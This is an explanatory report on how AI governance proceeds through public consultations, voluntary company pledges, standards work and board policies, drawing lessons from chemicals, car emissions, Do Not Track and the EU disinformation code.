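# Consultations, voluntary commitments, standards groups and board policies in AI governance: how the sequence works and what it has changed

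## What are the steps, and in what order do they usually come?

AI governance means deciding how companies may build, test and sell artificial intelligence, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some of it consists of binding rules, which are laws, regulations or orders that a public authority can enforce with penalties. The largest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Much more of it consists of documents that no authority can enforce directly, which lawyers call soft law. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, includes private standards, codes of conduct and oversight systems inside a corporate board. According to Tech Monitor, researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019.

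Four steps recur in the years before a binding rule: a public consultation, a voluntary commitment, standards work and a board policy. In practice, they have often departed from this order, in which a government asks questions, companies make promises, technical committees write down the details and boards put them into effect.

### The four steps

In a consultation, a public body such as a ministry or regulator formally invites comments on a question or a draft before it decides. Companies, trade associations, academics, campaign groups and private citizens send written replies. The process produces a call for comments, the replies and usually an official summary or response, none of which obliges a company to do anything. Whether the government has to respond depends on the procedure. A US agency that proposes a regulation must normally take comments and answer the significant ones, but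 an agency that issues a "request for information" doesn't have to do anything after reading the replies.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. The best-known case in AI is the set of eight promises that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023. The promises fill three pages (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*) and cover matters such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its failures) and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. A company that misleads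 the public about keeping such a promise may still break ordinary consumer-protection law, which penalizes the deception rather than the broken promise.

Governments put very different amounts of pressure on firms. In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, the political scientist Kathryn Harrison distinguishes negotiated agreements from open challenges. In a negotiated agreement, officials expect particular firms to comply and often hint at regulation if they do not. An open challenge is one that any firm may take up or ignore. The White House pledge seems closer to a negotiated agreement. The AI Pact is closer to an open challenge, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as an invitation to developers and users of AI to comply with the Act's key obligations.

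Standards bodies are usually private organisations whose working groups write technical specifications by consensus. ISO and IEC do this internationally; CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe, and their joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. A body's members can start a project themselves, or a government can ask for one. Experts, many of them company employees, then negotiate the text. The result is a numbered document such as ISO/IEC 42001, finished in 2023, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards are not binding in themselves, but EU law gives legal effect to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement until someone shows otherwise. In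 the United States, a public agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does comparable work and publishes voluntary guidance.

A board policy is a rule or structure that a company's governing body adopts to establish who oversees AI risk and who can stop a project. The company starts the process, and its directors and senior executives decide the wording. The policy may be a committee charter, an internal resolution or a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy on how the company tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The policy binds people inside the company because the board can dismiss an executive who ignores it, but the same board can usually rewrite it.

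Board policies set out who in a company is responsible for handling risk, which pledges tend to leave open. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the 2023 pledges required red-teaming but didn't say whether senior people had to see the results before deciding on a release. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which makers of general-purpose AI models may sign to show how they meet the AI Act, goes further. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for severe risks (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

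### Why governments begin here, and why companies agree

In July 2023, the US federal government was short of two things needed to pass an AI law: a majority and some shared idea of what the law should contain. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was planning a "crash course" on AI for senators. The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that the White House might feel "stymied by the split Congress" and wanted to look as if it was doing something. She was guessing as an outsider, but *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) gave a similar account, describing the pledges as an immediate measure ahead of a longer effort to get laws through Congress.

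Even when a legislature has the votes to pass a law, speed is a reason to use these steps. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* argues that regulation needs lengthy procedure, and AI products change faster than that. Officials may also want to see an idea tried before they fix it in law. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* calls soft law a "living laboratory" for requirements such as audits and risk assessments. The EU had the votes for a statute and still used the steps. Its lawmakers could agree that a high-risk system needs good quality management, but they left technical committees to work out what that means in a software company.

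Harrison lists three reasons why a profit-seeking firm makes voluntary commitments. The change may save it money, its customers or investors may want it, or the firm may hope to avoid regulation and legal liability. The last reason is called forestalling, which means making a voluntary promise so that a binding rule becomes less likely, later or weaker. Forestalling is fairly common in other industries. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. The survey dates from 1997 and concerns pollution, so it shows only a motive that AI companies could plausibly share.

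OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, gave another reason in 2023, saying that the White House promises would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate on new laws. A company that helps write voluntary commitments has a fair chance of seeing its own practices in later laws. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR (2023) that large established firms like such arrangements because they expect the rules to favour them, while newcomers have no say. Some firms also want credit for work they are already doing, a motive that Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work* found among participants in a US programme on toxic chemicals.

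### Sixteen events, 2016 to 2026

The table labels each event with its step and includes binding rules for comparison. Dates for the AI Act and its standards come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Place | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | United States | Consultation | The White House science office invites public comment on AI and its governance |
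| 2017 | International | Standards work | ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI |
| February 2020 | EU | Consultation | The Commission publishes a white paper on AI and asks for comments |
| January 2023 | United States | Standards work | NIST publishes its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework |
| May 2023 | EU | Standards work | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI |
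| July 2023 | China | Binding rule | Regulators issue rules for public generative AI services |
| July 2023 | United States | Voluntary commitment | Seven companies make eight promises to the White House |
| September 2023 | United States | Board policy | Anthropic publishes a frontier safety framework approved by its board |
| September 2023 | Canada | Voluntary commitment | The government launches a voluntary code for advanced generative AI |
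| May 2024 | UK and South Korea | Voluntary commitment | Sixteen organisations promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks |
| July 2024 | EU | Binding rule | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| September 2024 | Australia | Consultation, standards work | The government asks for comments on mandatory guardrails and issues a voluntary standard the same day |
| July 2025 | EU | Voluntary commitment | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
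| September 2025 | California | Binding rule | The state enacts a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks |
| October 2026 | EU | Standards work | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard under the AI Act |
| December 2026 | EU | Binding rule | A ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent takes effect |

The EU rows begin in the expected order, with a consultation four years before the law, but the later steps do not follow that order. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared more than two years after the Act. Missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers in 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so a step that is supposed to prepare for a law delayed part of it. The Code of Practice also came after the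 Act. It takes the place of standards for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not requested any for those models by October 2026, but signing it brings no presumption of conformity.

In the United States, several steps happened at once. NIST's framework was six months old when the seven companies signed in July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) reports that two federal bodies had recently issued requests for information on AI governance. The White House was already drafting an executive order. Five days after the announcement, four of the signatories launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A later administration rescinded the executive order, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary promises. China issued binding rules on generative AI in July 2023, when,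 according to Mondaq's *AI leaders commit to White House supported guidelines*, US legislators were still gathering information.

One step can also lead to another. Anthropic's framework predates the Seoul commitments by eight months, and at Seoul sixteen organisations promised to publish similar documents. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) also commits them to assign internal roles for managing risk and to take account of international standards, so a single pledge gives rise to both board policies and standards work. Pledges can also accompany a law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to meet the AI Act's labelling duties by the time those duties took effect in August 2026.

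The order is loose at best. Consultations tend to open early and standards to be finished late. Pledges and board policies come at almost any point, including after the law has passed.

### Four levels of outcome

People who call one of these steps a success may mean quite different things by it. This report uses four levels:

1. Companies took part: they replied, signed or sent experts.
2. A document appeared, such as a code, a standard or a safety framework.
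3. Development practice changed: a company tested, secured, delayed or redesigned a model differently.
4. Harm fell, or a risk of harm did.

Harrison makes a similar distinction in environmental policy between outputs such as inspections, outcomes such as emissions, and impacts on health or nature. She observes that evaluators tend to measure whatever is easiest to count.

Evidence that a company has reached one level can fail to show that it has reached the next. In 2023 OpenAI and the other signatories promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems. OpenAI had joined the commitment and published a "bug bounty" programme, so it appeared to meet the first two levels. But according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the programme excluded issues with the company's models, which were the subject of the promise. Wang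 and colleagues, working from company documents up to the end of 2024, nevertheless credited OpenAI on both of their bounty indicators. The two assessments may reflect different dates or different readings of the promise. Either way, knowing that the programme existed was not enough to establish what it covered. Even if it had covered everything, a researcher would still need to know whether outsiders found serious flaws, whether OpenAI fixed them and whether anyone would otherwise have exploited them.

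A company may also be doing more than its score reflects. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights.

Often nobody collected the evidence for the upper levels. Harrison reports that of 137 voluntary environmental agreements the European Commission studied in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring. Companies that make AI pledges largely supply the evidence themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories that define safety, assess their own performance against that definition and interpret the results.

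### Compared with what?

A pledge gets credit for a later change in a company's practice only if the company would have acted differently without it. Harrison distinguishes three comparisons, each harder than the last: with an earlier year, with "business as usual" (what would have happened with no programme), and with what a different policy, such as regulation, would have achieved.

The German cement industry shows why comparing results with an earlier year is not enough. In 1995, German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 they had met most of their commitments. But research summarised in Resources found that the cement industry's fuel efficiency had improved each year by about as much as it had over the previous two decades, so the industry had promised roughly what it was already doing.

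The same doubt applies to the White House pledge. All sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company selling a model wants buyers to know what it can do. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* observed that many established companies already used independent testers and published papers on risks.

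Self-selection makes this worse, because the firms that sign are often the ones already inclined to comply. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the companies that signed in July 2023 later scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Signing early could have caused the gap, but the researchers think it more likely that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Harrison notes that self-selection can also hide a real effect when a programme pays firms to join and attracts those that would otherwise have done least. The White House offered no subsidy, so the greater risk is overstating the effect of its commitments.

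A researcher would ideally compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. This is sometimes possible for environmental programmes. One such comparison found that Climate Wise, a US scheme for cutting greenhouse gases, had little or no effect on fuel use. It is much harder for the most advanced AI, because the leading US developers signed at almost the same time, leaving few comparable companies that had not. Researchers therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a company's earlier practice, the timing of a change, or a decision that disadvantaged the company and that it explicitly tied to the promise.

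## What did the same steps achieve in chemicals, cars and online privacy?

Four older voluntary programmes have run long enough for researchers and officials to see their results. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is the best studied because many US chemical companies never joined it, which gives researchers a comparison group that AI lacks.

### Responsible Care

The main US trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident damaged the reputation of them all. The association therefore made the programme a condition of membership.

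*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six chemical industry codes that listed more than 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year. The industry association said it would remove persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements. Its board consisted of executives from chemical companies, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

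King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory to find out whether members polluted less. US manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to this public register since 1987. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of industry, and scored the plant by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions.

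Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members by one method, but the difference was not statistically significant by a second, which looks at whether companies changed after joining or leaving. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm and more confident that it did not speed up improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple comparison with an earlier year would have made the programme look successful, even though the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside it.

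Few companies joined or left during those years, which weakens the second method. To address self-selection in another way, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used conditions at an owner's other plants to predict whether the owner would belong to the programme. Those conditions should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In an early version of the study, members' plants again showed no reduction in pollution relative to their size, and some estimates put their toxicity-weighted air pollution 7–9% higher.

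The same two economists found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year between 1988 and 2001, a cut of 69.3%. A different method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The results for safety and pollution may differ partly because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. The safety gains may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010.

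Companies also gained some protection for their reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began.

The association announced in 2002 that it would bring in outside auditors, launched the audits in 2005 and required every member to complete one by the end of 2007. The auditors certify that a company has a management system for matters such as pollution and safety, but they do not hold it to a level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013). The published version of *Third-Party Certification* (2019), which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation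 of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

These two results are weaker evidence against outside checks than they appear, because the auditors had no emissions target to check against, and laws and regulations had come to cover much of the programme. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that they covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

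Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, faced stronger outside pressure than members of the chemical association. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to back its codes.

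### The carmakers' agreement

In March 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreement gives a starting point of 186 grams in 1995 and an interim target range of 165–170 grams for 2003. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach 140 grams by 2009. All of them used the same laboratory test, and an EU decision in 2000 set up yearly monitoring.

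ACEA's members met the interim target, with an average of 163.7 grams in 2003. Progress then slowed, with the average falling 5.6 grams over the next four years. It reached 153.3 grams in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). By then the carmakers had made about 70% of the promised cut. Some of that came from buyers switching to diesel cars, which emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre, although the Commission's figures suggest the switch accounted for only a few grams after 2000.

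The limit applied to the combined fleet of ACEA's members, so no single company could break the promise, and each had some reason to leave the expensive work to the others.

By February 2007 the Commission had announced that it would propose a law. ACEA's average then fell by 4.7 grams in 2008 alone, but the published averages can't separate the effect of the planned law from other causes. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says carmakers brought in fuel-saving technology partly because regulation was coming. It also names record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions, and a recession began in 2008.

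The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the collective promise with a target for each manufacturer. The targets were adjusted for the weight of each manufacturer's cars and designed to produce an EU average of 130 grams. They applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. Until 2018 the penalty per car was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A manufacturer that sold a million cars in 2015 and missed its target by five grams would have owed €235 million. The Commission also had to publish every manufacturer's result by name.

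Even this law depended on how well emissions were measured. *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (European Court of Auditors, 2024) reported that average emissions from new cars began to drop significantly only in 2020, mainly because people bought electric vehicles. It found that combustion cars emitted no less on real roads than before, even though laboratory figures had improved for years, and it criticised the checks on manufacturers' declared values.

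### Do Not Track

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body for the web, set up a working group to let people tell websites not to track them. The technical part was fairly simple. A browser adds a short signal to its requests for web pages, and by 2018 all the major browsers could send it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The group also had to settle what a website should do when it received the signal, which it addressed in a companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (W3C, 2019).

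Members of the Do Not Track standards group needed to agree on what "tracking" meant. Advertising companies would stop using a person's browsing history to choose adverts, but they wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences. Privacy groups objected to the collection itself. The commentary *The End of Do Not Track* described almost no common ground between the two sides. In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the advertising industry, left the group. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that a co-chair, Peter Swire, left the same month and doubted that the group could succeed. Twitter and Pinterest promised to honour the Do Not Track signal anyway, but each decided for itself which tracking to stop.

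Browser makers gave up little by sending the Do Not Track signal, while websites that obeyed it stood to lose advertising income. The W3C could not compel websites to adopt its specification, and companies lost nothing by ignoring the signal. The group closed on 17 January 2019. Its main specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, ended as a "Note" rather than a standard because too few had put it into use. In a draft explanation, members blamed a lack of willing W3C members, but Wendy Seltzer of the W3C suggested that the lack was of willing websites.

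In its last phase, the group tried to show that Do Not Track could manage consent under EU privacy law, but most websites adopted consent banners instead. California later gave legal force to a similar, newer signal, Global Privacy Control, by requiring businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a valid request to stop selling a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations that it had ignored such requests, among other things. California's legislators had defined the "sale" of data in statute, so companies no longer had to agree on a definition before the signal could take effect.

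### The Disinformation Code

Online platforms and advertisers agreed on the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The companies promised, for example, to make political advertising more transparent and to act against fake accounts, and they reported on their own work. The Commission reviewed the first years in 2020 and found that companies applied the code unevenly, lacked shared definitions and gave outsiders too little data to judge the results. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the code had not succeeded in holding platforms accountable.

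The signatories agreed on a stronger version in 2022, while EU lawmakers were completing the Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services pose to society and to pay for yearly independent audits, with large fines if they don't comply. The new code was written to fit this law. Transparency Centre's *The Code* counts 43 commitments and 128 specific measures in the current text. On 13 February 2025, the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Act, effective from 1 July.

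Signing remains voluntary, but it now has legal consequences. According to EUbusiness, full adherence may count as a suitable way for a very large platform to reduce its risks. Jahangir (2025), in *EU Disinformation Code Takes Effect Amid Censorship Claims and Trade Tensions*, adds that auditors will check whether platforms keep the commitments. The signatories asked for this change. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* names X as the one major platform that did not take part. X had left the code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. The power to expel a member would have been useless against a company that wanted to leave, but X still has to obey the Act.

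The code still lacks an agreed measure of its effect. When the Commission endorsed it in 2025, signatories had not yet put into practice the "Structural Indicators", which are meant to show how much disinformation circulates on each platform. IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* notes that the endorsement came with a call to do so. The platforms' first reports under the new arrangement cover July to December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026), they describe the measures that signatories say they are taking. Auditors can test whether a platform took those measures, but this doesn't show whether its users saw less disinformation as a result.

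### What an evaluator can measure in AI

King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same units. They warned that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI developers largely assess themselves and report no common measure comparable to pounds of a chemical or grams per kilometre. Terms such as "adequate safeguards", like "tracking" in online privacy, are less precise than a carbon dioxide limit.

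Most of the things outsiders can easily count, such as published safety frameworks and the time external testers had with a model, are inputs. The management practices in Responsible Care were also inputs, and members of that programme adopted them without cutting pollution faster than other companies.

Effects on rare harms are even harder to measure. King and Lenox left accidents out of their analysis because they happen too rarely to reveal much about one company's performance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed 2,963 plants and 14 years of data to estimate an effect on accidents. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the worst harms that their policies address have not occurred.

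Self-regulation can be easier when there are few companies, since each can watch the others. The nuclear operators had this advantage, but regulation also limited competition between them, and a public authority could shut down their plants. The companies that signed the White House pledge in 2023 were competing intensely, and no US agency had a comparable power over their models.

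## Do consultations change the rules that follow?

In a consultation, a public authority writes the text and outsiders try to change it before it becomes final, whereas chemical companies and carmakers wrote their own promises.

### From the call to the final text

A full consultation has five stages, though many consultations skip some of them. Officials may start with a call for evidence when they want to learn about a problem and have no draft. They then publish a list of questions or a draft rule and open a comment period, which usually lasts several weeks. After reading the replies, they publish a response and then a revised text.

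US regulations go through the most formal kind of consultation, known as notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to consider comments on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored significant comments. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) lists exceptions to the law, including military and foreign affairs, grants, contracts and general statements of policy. An agency may also skip the process by claiming "good cause".

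Consultations on AI have mostly been looser than this. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public nine main questions and 52 sub-questions about the risks of AI models whose weights anyone can download, and allowed five weeks for replies. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the agency's July report mentioned the consultation without showing how the comments had influenced it. Colombia's science ministry allowed just over a week for comments on its AI roadmap in early 2024. Six days later it published a final version with the same structure and content as the draft, although the ministry told the researchers it had incorporated relevant contributions. Some bodies do explain their revisions, as California's expert working group did in *The California Report on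 Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after receiving more than 60 replies to its draft.

### How researchers look for influence

Researchers usually test influence by coding comments. They record what each commenter asked for, such as a weaker limit or a later deadline, and check whether the final rule is closer to that request than the proposed rule was. If changes across many rules favour business requests more often than others, they infer that business has more influence.

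Early studies of this kind found little sign of a business advantage, according to the research review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the commenters rose.

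Newer work with far more data suggests that comments in general matter less. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 70,075 comments. They split each rule into its separate obligations, such as a reporting duty or an emission threshold, and used AI to match comments to them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the rest, but the difference within any single rulemaking was too uncertain to establish. Obligations that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

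Fan and Yao's result makes it hard to treat comments as the main cause of revisions, but it does not refute the older finding about business. They looked at one agency, measured whether a clause changed rather than whether a particular commenter got what it wanted, and had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it.

Agencies also have a legal reason to discuss comments that they don't intend to follow. The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Tran and colleagues report his finding that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected their requests. Love's explanation is that a written answer helps an agency defend its rule in court.

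Much lobbying happens before a draft rule exists, so comparing the draft with the final text misses it. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA proceedings on toxic air pollution, and The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* reports that regulated firms dominated both the detailed comments and the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules were meant to protect took part in only a few of those contacts. Firms can lobby again when the White House budget office reviews a rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a study of more than 1,500 regulations, found that rules were more likely to change during this review when only business groups had lobbied. It found no such pattern for public interest groups.

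The method can also misjudge influence. If officials write a draft to please an industry, the industry supports it and the text stays the same, so the researcher records no influence. An agency may also include a harsh clause that it expects to drop, and when it does, the industry appears to have won a concession. Agencies also revise rules for reasons unrelated to the consultation, such as a court decision or a change of president.

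### Who answers when the subject is AI

Tran and colleagues collected 40 US federal proposals and requests for information related to AI, which had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, and studied the 2,664 that remained. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group.

The researchers found that AI companies don't overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in their comments. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so some companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations. Self-citation was common in every group, but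 38 of the 779 organisations accounted for more than half of it.

A count of citations can't show whether a comment persuaded anyone. Tran and colleagues couldn't test this because many of the 40 consultations never led to a regulation. They also point out that AI companies have other ways to reach officials, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

Few members of the public reply to consultations. The NTIA received 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals, and Colombia received 73, more than half from academics. Aaronson and Moreno also studied a much larger Australian consultation and judged none of the three governments "responsive". Australian officials did, however, say the comments helped lead to a temporary expert group.

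### The EU's expert group and its "red lines"

The European Commission consulted experts before it consulted the public. In June 2018 it set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch reports in *No red lines* that 23 of the expert group's 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, and that lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26. AlgorithmWatch also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

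The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, took public comments until 1 February 2019 and released the final version on 8 April. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately criticised the result in a newspaper article.

In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens and systems that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the group's chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" too. AlgorithmWatch found neither expression in the final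 guidelines, which refer to "concerns" and "tensions" instead. In the extract that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but considered them the best in the world on the subject.

Another member, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, saw the process differently. She runs the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE and helped lead the work on the group's checklist for developers. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the outcome "a breakthrough" by a very diverse group. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström agreed with Metzinger's charge of "ethical white-washing", but he was not neutral, because he had helped Metzinger write text that the group did not use. The digital rights organisation Access Now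 urged the Commission to lay down red lines itself.

Metzinger's account is that of one participant, and the number of industry members does not prove that they decided the outcome. If he is right, the important exchange took place inside the group, and a researcher comparing public comments with the final guidelines would have missed it.

The group then tested its checklist. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the pilot began on 26 June 2019, when the group also published its policy recommendations. These called for risk-based regulation. They also called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, two months after the red lines had disappeared. The final checklist came out in July 2020.

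### The 2020 White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out options for a law, with an online questionnaire open until 14 June. Two members of the expert group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

The Commission received 1,215 replies to the questionnaire and more than 400 position papers. Its later impact assessment counted replies from 406 individuals, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations, 152 academic institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others. The respondents chose to reply, so their answers don't measure European opinion.

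In the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 42% of those who answered the question on legislation wanted a new law, 33% thought existing laws might have gaps, and 3% thought existing laws were fully sufficient. Among small and medium-sized companies, 41% saw a need for new legislation, compared with 11% of large companies.

The table compares the White Paper and the replies with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which it published in April 2021.

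| Topic | White Paper, February 2020 | Replies | Proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems face strict duties | High-risk uses | 43% agreed with this limit, 31% did not | High-risk uses |
| What the duties are | Six requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping | 83–91% called each one important | Largely the same requirements |
| Identifying people by face or gait in public places | A public debate | 28% wanted a ban | A ban on live use by police, with exceptions |
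| Scoring and manipulating people | No ban | Civil society groups asked for bans | Bans on social scoring by public authorities and on some manipulative systems |
| Checks before sale | Prior assessment, with a role for outside bodies | Business preferred self-assessment; 28% of all respondents chose outside assessment | Self-assessment for most high-risk uses |
| Public register | None | Civil society groups asked for one | An EU database of high-risk systems |
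| Human rights impact assessment | None | Civil society groups asked for one for all AI | None |
| Voluntary label for other systems | Yes | 50% in favour, 34% against | None; encouragement of codes of conduct |

The White Paper included the focus on high-risk uses and most of the duties before anyone replied, so respondents may have helped to keep them but did not introduce them. The consultation is more likely to have influenced the bans and the public register, because the White Paper contained neither.

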